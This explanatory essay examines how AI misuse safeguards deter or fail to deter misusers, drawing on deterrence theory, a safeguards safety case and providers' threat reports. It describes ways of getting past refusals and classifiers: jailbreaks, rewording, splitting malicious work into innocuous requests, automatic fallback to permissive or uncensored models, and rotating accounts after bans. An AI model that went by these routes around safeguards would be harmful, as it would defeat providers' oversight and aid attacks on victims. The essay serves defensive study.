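# How one misuser's success against AI safeguards affects others, and what model refusals deter

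## What are model refusals, and how can one misuser's success affect others?

A refusal occurs when an AI model, or a filter attached to it, declines a request. Providers, the companies that run the models, train them to refuse requests such as those for help writing malicious software or building weapons. They also ban some of the people who keep asking and report a few to the police. Providers want to stop particular requests and to discourage people from trying at all. Discouragement is harder to study because it depends on what people believe about their chances of success, and those beliefs can change when somebody else gets past the safeguards.

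Suppose a man who wants to extort money from a hospital spends a week trying to get a model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model refuses many times, but eventually one version of the request works, and he boasts about it on a forum. A stranger who had the same plan, but gave up on the same model a month ago, reads the boast and might try again.

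Something like the first half of that story happened in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards (measures against misuse) meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Soon afterwards, a hacker claimed to have a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic said it was not a real one. It is much harder to find out whether anyone who read the claim then tried it themselves.

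### The layers a request meets

Refusal is one of several layers of safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth", meaning that no single layer stops everything, but together they make misuse difficult. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give the fullest list of safeguards in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their list is for a hypothetical developer and includes measures they expect leading AI companies to use, so it is a plausible design rather than a survey of practice.

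Access rules apply first because they determine who can send requests. The hypothetical developer checks users' identities, which makes it hard for a banned user to open a new account. Anthropic set a stricter rule for Mythos 5, a real system that shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. It released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, so the man with the hospital plan would have access only to Fable 5.

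The model itself may then refuse his request, because developers train it to decline certain requests. In Clymer and colleagues' example, they train it to follow a written constitution that forbids helping with the harm in question.

Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that detect and block harmful requests or outputs. In the hypothetical design, one classifier checks every request before the model sees it, and therefore before the trained refusal can act. Another checks the request and the answer together. Either can block immediately, and both log what they block. Running a strong classifier over all traffic costs money, so Anthropic has described a cheaper arrangement in which a simple probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. This adds about 1% more computation. When the Fable 5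 classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request instead.

These classifiers block some harmless requests on purpose. They let through only requests that look very clearly safe, so that fewer dangerous ones get past. Anthropic calls this the safety margin. A blocked request is therefore weak evidence that the user meant harm, which matters when a provider considers penalties.

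The remaining layers act later. Monitoring checks past use for patterns of misuse. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. If the logged incidents are serious enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur might spend, and retrains its models on them every 24 hours.

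### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which unlock one behaviour, to universal ones, which unlock a wide range. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a narrow jailbreak in Fable 5 that got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, found that several weaker ones could do them too, and classed the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it says government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thinks making any model completely jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

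Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer a model without safeguards would give. The procedure must be automatic or trivial for a person to follow, so someone who finds it on a forum can use it without any skill at prompting. A narrow jailbreak helps that person only if they want the specific thing it unlocks.

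How much a jailbreak helps other misusers depends on whether they can get it, as well as on how broadly it works. A universal jailbreak that its finder reports in confidence may help nobody else, while a narrow one on a popular website could help everyone with the matching aim. Anthropic's proposed draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks scores breadth and availability separately, perhaps for this reason. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero for "discoverability", however much it unlocks.

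### Denial and punishment

To deter people is to make them believe that they will lose more from an action than they can expect to gain, which is roughly how the political scientist Joseph Nye defines it in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). The standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment comes from Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) and a monograph he wrote two years earlier. Deterrence by denial discourages an attempt by making it less likely to succeed or harder to carry out. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards. Snyder was writing about war, where troops who can hold the ground deter an invader by denial, and nuclear missiles that can destroy the invader's cities deter by punishment.

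Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, gives a simple condition for deterrence to work, which he takes from the political scientist Alexander George:

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the attacker's cost, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of a successful attack. If B is 10 and C + R is 30, the attack stops being worthwhile once p passes one quarter. Yamashita also reproduces Snyder's comparison of the two kinds of deterrence, in which punishment usually combines a low probability with heavy damage, and denial combines a high probability with light damage.

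None of these writers was discussing AI models, so sorting a provider's safeguards under Snyder's headings extends the theory, but it works fairly well for most layers. Trained refusals and classifiers count as denial, because the ransomware request nearly always fails and the man has wasted an afternoon. Referral to the police counts as punishment, and is rare but potentially ruinous. The formula fits less well, because someone looking for a jailbreak spends hours on it whether or not any penalty follows.

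Access rules are a form of denial when they keep a person out. They also make punishment possible when they tie an account to a real name. Monitoring provides the information needed for a ban or a referral, but by itself it is neither denial nor punishment.

Bans are hard to classify because they take something away from the user, which looks like a penalty, and also get in the way of the next attempt. Snyder thought nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between these two functions, and the more recent article *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* also finds that they overlap. Clymer and colleagues in effect treat a ban as denial. When they test safeguards, they tell a tester when a ban would have come instead of banning the account, and add the time it would take to get around the ban to that tester's total. That is reasonable for an amateur who can open another account, but it leaves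 out the effect on someone whose business depends on the account, or who takes the ban as a hint that the police may get involved.

Andenas (1966), in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment*, separates a punishment's effect on the person who receives it from its effect on everyone else. Banning the first man may stop him, but the ban cannot deter the stranger if the stranger never learns of it.

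### Attribution and its three errors

Punishment depends on attribution, which means working out whether misuse happened and who was responsible for it. A ban or a police report aimed at the wrong person is unjust and leaves the guilty person unpunished. Nye points out that denial does not depend on attribution, and this mostly carries over to AI. For example, a model can refuse to write ransomware without knowing who is asking. The point carries over less well to safeguards whose strictness varies with the user.

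The three ways of getting attribution wrong have standard names, and *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) illustrates each with a case from cyber conflict.

A false alarm is a perceived attack that never took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database to the FBI. The activity was a simulation run by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.

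A missed detection is a real attack that the victim does not notice. The Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed bad parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by insiders.

Misidentification occurs when the victim notices the attack but blames the wrong party. In 1998 the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into its computers to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq, and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

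An AI provider could make the same errors. Banning a security teacher who was preparing a class would be a false alarm. Failing to notice the man with the ransomware would be missed detection. If he used a stolen account and the provider banned its owner, that would be misidentification. Nye's warning that finding the machine is not the same as finding the instigator applies here almost unchanged, since the provider first sees an account, not the person using it.

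In a layered system like the one Clymer and colleagues describe, classifiers both block harmful requests and log the incidents that can lead to a ban. A misuser whose jailbreak gets past the classifiers therefore gets the harmful answer and leaves no entry in that log. The misuser then also escapes punishment, unless later monitoring detects the jailbreak.

### Four routes from one misuser to the next

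A spillover is a change in other misusers' chances, costs or willingness that follows from one actor's success. It can come about in at least four ways:

- The technique spreads. The first man posts, sells or passes on his jailbreak, and how much this helps others depends on how easily they can get hold of it and how much skill they need to turn it into a working attack, two of the things that Anthropic's draft scale tries to grade.
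- Suspicion shifts to the first actor. If investigators already have a notorious culprit in view, they may put other people's misuse down to him, and Baliga and colleagues show in a formal model that this can embolden everyone else.
- Others come to expect success or impunity. They hear that somebody got through, or got away with it, and a review of research on rule-breaking by NSI (2024) finds that people respond mostly to the risk they perceive, which is often far from the real one.
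- Enforcement staff are overloaded. The people who review flagged accounts have only so many hours, and economists who model crime waves describe the same strain on the police: more crimes stretch the force, which makes the next crime more tempting.

The evidence for these is uneven. Anthropic's scale is about AI, but it is a proposal for grading jailbreaks and includes no count of how many people have copied one. The evidence for the other three comes from formal theory and from research on crime and cyber conflict, and applying it to users of AI models is an inference.

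A successful jailbreak can also affect honest users through the provider's response. After the US government reacted to the Amazon report with export controls, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users. It later trained a new classifier to block the technique in the report, but the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Both disruptions resulted from one successful jailbreak, but neither is a spillover in the sense used here, because neither makes misuse easier or more attractive.

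Each of the four routes can operate without the others. The man on the forum might boast but keep his method to himself, in which case the stranger gains only confidence. A claim like the disputed one about Fable 5 could raise some readers' hopes whether or not the jailbreak worked. Or he might publish a method that the provider blocks the next day, so that it no longer works when the stranger tries it, even though news of the original success is still spreading. Overload can also occur without any change in suspicion. If all attackers doubled their attacks, the police or a provider's review team would have twice the work, but in Baliga and colleagues' model no attacker would gain cover from the others, because suspicion depends on how active each attacker is relative to the rest.

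Each route therefore needs its own evidence. To show that a technique spread, a researcher would need to find the same jailbreak in unconnected accounts after its first use. To show that expectations changed, they would need to compare what would-be misusers believed about their chances before and after they heard the news. For suspicion, they would look for misuse that investigators wrongly attributed to a well-known actor. For overload, they would measure how long flagged accounts wait for a human reviewer and how many never get one.

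## How can a refusal deter a would-be misuser?

A jailbreak, a ban or a rumour of either affects a would-be misuser only if it changes his decision to try. He tries the model if

pB − c − qS > v

Here p is the chance of getting useful help, B is what the help is worth to him, c is the effort of getting it, q is the chance of a penalty, S is how much the penalty would hurt, and v is the value of his best alternative. (In the earlier condition for military deterrence, p stood for the chance of retaliation, which is closer to q here.)

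With the illustrative values B = 100, p = 0.2, c = 10, q = 0.1 and S = 50, the help is worth 20 on average, the effort takes away 10 and the risk of a penalty takes away 5, so the attempt is worth 5. The man who wants to extort a hospital tries the model if his alternative is worth 3.

Now suppose the model refuses more persistently, so he expects to spend longer rewording his requests. If c rises to 16, the attempt is worth −1, and he takes the alternative. Another man, whose v is 0 because he has no worthwhile alternative, gives up.

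The form of this calculation comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources elsewhere. Becker did not think this required perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. Ehrlich (1996), in *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses*, gave nearly the same formula as the one used here: the expected payoff, minus the direct costs, minus the wages the offender could have earned legally, minus the probability of conviction times the penalty.

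Ehrlich also assumed that each person will break the law only if they expect to gain more than some threshold. The threshold reflects their distaste for crime, and we can add it to v in the formula above. Someone who finds extortion repugnant then has a high v even if they have no other way to make money.

These thresholds explain why a stronger safeguard changes some people's behaviour and not others'. When c goes from 10 to 16, only people whose v lies between −1 and 5 decide not to try. Those above 5 would not have tried anyway, and those below −1 still try, perhaps because they enjoy the contest with the filter. Ehrlich concluded that the total amount of crime can respond to incentives even if most active offenders ignore them, because some people are always near their threshold.

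Researchers on AI misuse have started to reason the same way. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that models can already do harmful work, and that what matters now is whether the profit exceeds the cost. It predicts that models will reduce the cost of attacks and increase the profit from each one. In the example, if B rises to 110 and c falls from 16 to 12, the attempt is worth 5 again and the first man would try again. A provider whose safeguards deter him this year may therefore have to strengthen them next year to keep deterring him.

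### Four ways to lower the value of an attempt

Raising c by 6 lowers the value from 5 to −1. Cutting p from 0.2 to 0.14, raising q from 0.1 to 0.22, or raising S from 50 to 110 would have the same effect in the formula. Research on crime suggests that at least the two changes that concern punishment, raising q and raising S, are not equivalent in practice.

Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from his reviews of that research that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One explanation he gives is that an arrest itself has bad consequences, such as the disapproval of family and friends, however light the sentence. Becker explained it differently. His theory implies that offenders like taking risks if they respond more to a percentage change in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment.

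In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economic studies and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences. If this carries over to AI, a provider would deter more misuse by detecting more of it than by threatening harsher penalties. But none of these studies were about people using AI models, and a ban may have much milder social consequences than an arrest.

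### Blocking, delaying, displacing and deterring

When c is 10, the man whose alternative is worth 3 sends his requests, and four times out of five he gets nothing useful. The model blocks those attempts without deterring him, since he still makes them.

Failure may not stop him from trying again. He can't recover the effort he has already put in, so if he still thinks p is 0.2, another attempt is worth 5, just as the first was. He turns to his alternative only when his estimate of p falls to 0.18, while the man with no alternative keeps trying until his estimate falls to 0.15. A refusal can therefore deter a person from the next attempt by lowering his estimate of p, though whether refusals actually have this effect is an empirical question.

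Refusals delay a misuser when he eventually gets the help but has to work longer for it. If c rises only to 11, the attempt is still worth 4 and he goes ahead. The delay is useful if the provider fixes the jailbreak in the meantime, or the misuser runs out of money or patience.

If c rises to 16, both men stay away from the model. The man with an alternative is displaced, and the man without one is deterred altogether. The provider sees no request in either case.

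The hospital's safety may depend heavily on what the first man would do instead. If his alternative is another AI model that will write the same ransomware, the refusal has made him slightly worse off and the hospital no safer. If his alternative is an honest job, the hospital is safe from him. The formula includes both alternatives in v, so we can use it to predict that he will stop using the model, but not that he will give up crime. Becker made the related point that how many ordinary offences of one kind a person commits depends partly on the risks and penalties attached to other kinds.

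Displacement is a serious possibility for AI because safeguards differ so much between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes a minimum standard for safeguards proposed by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests in which some defences held up well and others were broken quickly and cheaply. It warns that terrorists refused by one model could look for another. The tests show that they have alternatives, but don't measure how many have switched.

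How much harm a refusal prevents depends on what the misuser could have done without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should test human subjects to directly measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. When the uplift is close to zero, refusing the request makes little difference to anyone except the user.

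### From one decision to an estimate of harm

Nobody can look up a misuser's B or v, so Clymer and colleagues measure nearly everything in units of time. Their paper is an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on the paper with outside researchers, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one of several possible paths for developers.

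The calculation covers only novices, meaning individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts a project as an attempt if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The man who spent a week trying to jailbreak a model would count only if his whole project took longer than two weeks and aimed at something larger than one hospital.

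The estimate combines three curves:

- The time-cost curve gives the probability that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of time. There is one version for a world without the AI assistant and another for an assistant with no safeguards.
- The willingness-to-pay distribution gives how long novices are prepared to keep going. Payment here means time rather than money.
- The safeguard evasion cost curve gives how long it takes to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards.

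The first two depend heavily on the judgement of experts on the threat, together with tests of what the model can do. The third comes from an experiment. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer pays people, called a red team, to try to get the model to answer them despite its safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The developer then plots how many requests each person got answered against the time it took.

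Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team stronger than a real novice. Its members are skilled at jailbreaking and earn more if they succeed. They can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real misuser has to ask for what he needs next. They can also search the internet for other people's jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, so the measured evasion time should fall when a jailbreak spreads.

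The developer uses these times to shift the time-cost curve. If a novice would make Q requests a day to an assistant without safeguards, r requests take him r/Q days. With safeguards he also needs the time E(r) to get them past, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In words, he reaches the same chance of success but reaches it later. Expected harm per year is then

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the share of novices who are willing to spend that long. The developer works this out for the assistant with safeguards and again for a world without the assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (The printed equation for the world without it uses the curve for an assistant with no safeguards. This looks like a misprint, because the paper defines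 a separate curve for that case.)

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that there are ten attempts a year and that getting past the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work. The same progress then takes twice as long, so a novice who spends 60 days gets only as far as he would have got in 30 without safeguards.

| Days the novice will spend | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the assistant, no safeguards | With the assistant and safeguards |
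|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 3 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 120 | 2 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.11** | **0.45** | **0.185** |

If each success does $100 million of damage, the assistant adds $34 million of expected harm a year without safeguards and $7.5 million with them. The developer compares the second figure with the most harm it is willing to accept, and improves the safeguards or restricts access if the figure exceeds that limit.

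### What the estimate assumes about deterrence

In the terms used above, AISI's calculation covers delay rather than deterrence, although AISI describes it as an estimate of how far safeguards dissuade people from misuse. The number of attempts and the time each novice is willing to spend are the same in every column of the table, so safeguards never persuade anybody not to start. In the calculation, they reduce harm only because more novices run out of time before they succeed.

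Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This holds for people whom safeguards deter. If three of the ten novices never begin because they expect refusals, the real harm with safeguards is lower than the estimate.

The calculation works less well if the assistant attracts people who would not otherwise have tried. Suppose there would have been only five attempts a year without the assistant, with the same mix of short and long ones. Expected successes without it would then be 0.055 instead of 0.11, so the assistant adds 0.13 instead of 0.075. The calculation uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, so entering the true figure of ten still gives 0.075. To get 0.13, the developer would have to enter more than 17 attempts or use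 a different number for each case.

The authors also assume that the assistant affects risk only through time. They count a ban as extra hours, as the previous section explained, so their model has no separate term for qS, the fear of a penalty. Leaving it out probably makes the risk estimate too high, which is the safer error. They also assume that the novice makes the same requests in the same order as he would without safeguards, however long each one takes. If jailbreaking were slow enough, the equations could give a lower risk with a safeguarded assistant than with no assistant. A real novice would give up on the assistant and go back to books and search engines, so a developer should not treat a negative result as evidence that the assistant reduces risk.

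The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so one novice's success neither encourages nor discourages the next. This is the assumption that matters most for how one misuser affects another. The simulation of a universal jailbreak's sudden release likewise assumes that the release doesn't change how often people make attempts. The method can therefore account for a jailbreak making misuse easier, but not for news of the jailbreak making more people want to try.

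Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none, and warn that combining many cautious assumptions can burden companies with false alarms. They also accept that the approach is hard to justify when a few requests can do serious harm, because the developer may not have time to respond.

### People who never send a request

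A provider can count its refusals, but the count leaves out everyone who decided not to ask. The count can also fall either because fewer people are trying or because the same people have found a jailbreak that the classifiers don't detect.

Search engines offer a better way to measure deterrence. In November 2013, Google and Microsoft announced that they were removing child abuse images from their indexes, filtering search results and showing warnings on certain searches. The Independent reported on a study that compared searches for such material before and after the change. Searches fell by 67%, but did not fall on Yandex, which had not introduced similar controls. The study counted attempts to find the material rather than blocked searches, and the comparison with Yandex gave some idea of what would have happened without the changes.

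Even so, the fall doesn't show how many people stopped looking and how many went somewhere other than a search engine. The companies also made several changes together, so the warnings may have caused most of the fall or very little of it. An AI provider could copy the design by introducing a safeguard in one place before another and comparing the number of harmful requests in each, including those that got through. It would still need information from other providers to find out where the missing users went.

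### Misjudged chances

Whether a misuser is deterred depends on what he believes p and q to be. In the original example, a man who thinks his chance of success is 0.1 values the attempt at −5 and doesn't try, although its actual value is 5. Another man, who thinks his chance is 0.3, still values the attempt at 9 after c rises to 16. A provider could improve its safeguards a great deal without deterring the second man, at least until he has tried them.

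Ehrlich's model allows for such differences, but assumes that people's expectations are somewhat connected to their real opportunities. The NSI review suggests that punishment is one way this connection forms, because being punished changes a person's estimate of how likely punishment is next time. That helps with people who have already been caught, but someone who has never used the AI model has to rely on what he hears.

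Changing people's beliefs may not be enough to deter them either. Nagin describes a study by Randi Hjalmarsson of young men in the United States who reached the age at which adult courts would try them. Their average estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Perceived risk may matter less than the theory suggests, or the change may have been too small to have a detectable effect. With the illustrative penalty of 50, an extra 5.2 percentage points of risk raises the expected penalty by 2.6, which would deter only people who were already close to deciding against offending.

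### Novices and experts

Safeguards that work on novices may do little against experts. An expert may be better at getting past them. If his p is 0.5, the attempt is worth 29 to him even with c at 16, so he tries unless he has a better option. Other experts may not need the model. A programmer who can write the ransomware himself has a high v, so a refusal hinders him little and prevents little harm.

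Research on crime gives some reason to expect that refusals deter skilled and unskilled AI users differently. MacLeod and Rivera found that people's responsiveness to deterrence varies considerably with their circumstances, and that the best policy for one group may not be the best for another. They did not study these two groups, so their findings support testing the groups separately but don't show which one refusals deter more.

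AISI has begun to separate them in its tests. Its fraud study covered three kinds of adversary: individuals without technical skills, skilled individuals and organised groups. AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 language models and assessed whether the answers were directly usable and whether they gathered information better than a basic web search. This measures what each kind of adversary might gain from a model, which is roughly pB, but not how long they would keep trying after a refusal.

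Clymer and colleagues leave expert misusers out of their estimate. In their safety case, they separately claim that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along the route they studied, based on expert judgement about the model's capabilities. That claim would not hold for a model that could give real help to a professional criminal group, and the developer would then need a second estimate with a different red team, a larger budget and much more persistence.

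## What do misusers do after a model refuses?

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. She had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user's six-part draft included hostile online comments about her and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped messaging.

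About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign. The report followed the draft closely but left out the part about Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the operation appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The company's investigators found that a hashtag in the progress report had appeared on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October onwards, alongside memes that did not seem to come from OpenAI's models. So the refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

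The campaign reached almost nobody. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user's own report, the platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so the small audience shouldn't be credited to the refusal. Across its other cases, OpenAI found that audience size depended more on which accounts posted the material than on whether AI had written it, so ChatGPT's help might have added very little.

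The user's colleagues also had other ways to do the work, so v (from the previous section) was high. The wider programme seems to have had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on its own computers.

OpenAI learned what the user did after its refusal only because the user came back for editing. If the user had done the editing with DeepSeek, OpenAI's records would have shown a refused request and nothing after it, the same as if the user had dropped the plan.

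### Rewording, and settling for less

Other misusers stay with the model that refused them and ask for something slightly different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its Claude models refused requests in several of these operations.

| Who was asking | What Claude refused | What happened next |
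|---|---|---|
| A Turkish company with an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Several requests, including work on a made-up dossier that Claude identified as political defamation | The company negotiated milder wording and kept building |
| A China-based actor linked to the security services | A weekly report on people thought to threaten public order | The actor asked again and got guidance naming ten private citizens to "control" |
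| A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them | The propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead |
| An Iranian developer of spyware | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | The developer built the spyware with Claude's help through other requests |
| A Chinese operation recruiting informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria | Help with covert interrogation and with fake personas on a large scale | Anthropic reports no follow-up |

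In the Central African case, the refusal may have protected somebody. A radio report that names a man as a militant could get him arrested or killed, and a vaguer report is less likely to. The propaganda operation carried on, so this refusal would be a failure if we counted only the misusers who gave up. But the propagandist could have added the names by hand afterwards.

The Iranian case shows why a high refusal rate can be misleading. A misuser needs useful help at some point in a whole project, not on every request, and he can send many requests in an afternoon. Suppose a model refuses nine out of ten openly malicious requests. If each request had an independent 10% chance of success, a misuser who sent twenty would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real requests are not independent, since a model that refuses once will probably refuse a close copy, so simple repetition works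 less well than this. Anthropic instead found the weakness in requests that did not look malicious individually.

A refusal can also come too late. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, described one such case in 2026. The user wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs that could send the traffic. The model wrote a basic version of the tool and began to refuse only when the purpose became clearer. He argued with it at length, but it kept refusing.

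By then he had his tool, but he understood little of the code, and whenever something broke he had to persuade the model to help him again. The late refusals made the tool harder to keep working, which may matter quite a lot for someone who can't program.

### Moving to another model

A provider's records normally end when a user leaves. Talos could follow people from one model to another because it used logs that AI coding tools store on the user's own machine.

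One of those people, a Spanish speaker, had set up an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of tasks by itself) to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model resisted, and he spent a lot of time trying to persuade it. He then switched to an uncensored model (one without trained refusals), which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

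Talos concludes overall that safeguards "did not provide much protection", because most of the actors it studied got models to comply without any sophisticated technique. It is unclear how far this generalises. Talos calls its collection of logs significant but doesn't say how many actors, models or refusals it covers, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. The sample also over-represents careless people who use AI coding tools heavily. Someone who asks a chatbot one harmful question in a browser and gives up after a refusal leaves no log of this kind. Some people in the sample may not have been misusers, since Talos often could not tell authorised security testing from a cover story.

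Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable, and its employees switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. In most other cases, we know only that misusers switched after a refusal, not why.

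Developers can also automate the switch to another model. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Some of the researchers were working on changes that could make a virus more dangerous. Such work might help with vaccines or with weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that the researchers intended harm. The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Later, the developer sent biology requests straight to more permissive models and added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude.

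For the researchers, a refusal from Claude had become almost no obstacle. One developer had worked out how to switch to another model, and dozens of customers no longer needed to know that Claude had refused.

Another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, and exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. However, Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and it is inferring that they led the researcher to choose weaker models. If it is right, the refusals did not stop the researcher but did make the help much less valuable.

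### After a ban

For well-organised groups, a ban is often no more discouraging than a refusal, even though it also ends access to the model's harmless uses. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. When the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool.

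These groups had money and staff, but some individuals prepare for bans too. One person in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation from 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Anthropic banned the accounts and expects the operator to try to open more.

Anthropic found a political influence campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. Tips like this are one of the few ways a company can learn where a person goes next.

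Some users no longer need the model by the time they are banned. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all of them, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so the ban stopped his design work but didn't shut the system down. In both cases, consistent early refusals would probably have prevented more than the later bans did.

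### The people who leave no case file

No misuser in these cases is known to have given up on his aim. We should expect this even if most people do give up.

Suppose a model refuses 100 people who want help with something harmful. Ninety stop after one session and ten carry on for 40 sessions. If the provider has a 5% chance of noticing misuse in each session, it will notice, on average, four or five of those who stopped and almost nine of those who carried on. About two-thirds of the misusers it notices will have persisted, although only a tenth of the group did.

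The way companies choose cases to publish makes the distortion worse. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse, and a person who asked one question and left would not fit that description. Threat reports can therefore show that refusals sometimes fail to deter people, but they give almost no information about how often. They are also little use for comparing providers, because a company whose refusals discouraged 99 people out of 100 could publish the same sort of stories as one whose refusals discouraged nobody.

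When a misuser goes silent after a refusal, it is also unclear what they did next. After Claude declined to help with covert interrogation, the operation in Syria may have abandoned the idea, planned it without AI, or asked another model.

A provider could learn more by tracking everyone it refuses, rather than only the users it investigates. It could record how many people who received a first refusal of a seriously harmful request in a given month sent another such request in the next 30 days, whether or not their accounts were ever flagged. This would include people who stopped after the refusal. The group would also include many harmless users whom a classifier had blocked by mistake, and people who moved to a competitor would look as if they had stopped. Sharing information between companies, as in the Kenyan case, would identify some of the people who moved.

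### How good are the alternatives?

If a misuser leaves after a refusal, the effect depends on what he can get elsewhere. In July 2026, counter-terrorism specialists published a pilot test of 27 models from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Twenty-three were open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run, and four were closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

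The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. They sent each request once, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. The models refused completely in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. Around a third of all the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would have found.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about matters such as planning and avoiding detection. They answered the same technical request 17% of the time when it was framed one way and 42% when it was framed another. Whether a model was open or closed mattered less than one might expect. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, were both among the safest. The exceptions were two open models whose refusal training somebody had deliberately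 removed, which answered 89% and 100% of the requests.

A determined misuser can try several models, so the average model's refusal rate doesn't limit him. If five models each refused 57% of requests independently, at least one of them would answer 94% of requests. The real figure is lower because models tend to refuse the same things. But he needs only one model if its refusal training has been removed, which people have done to large open models within days of their release.

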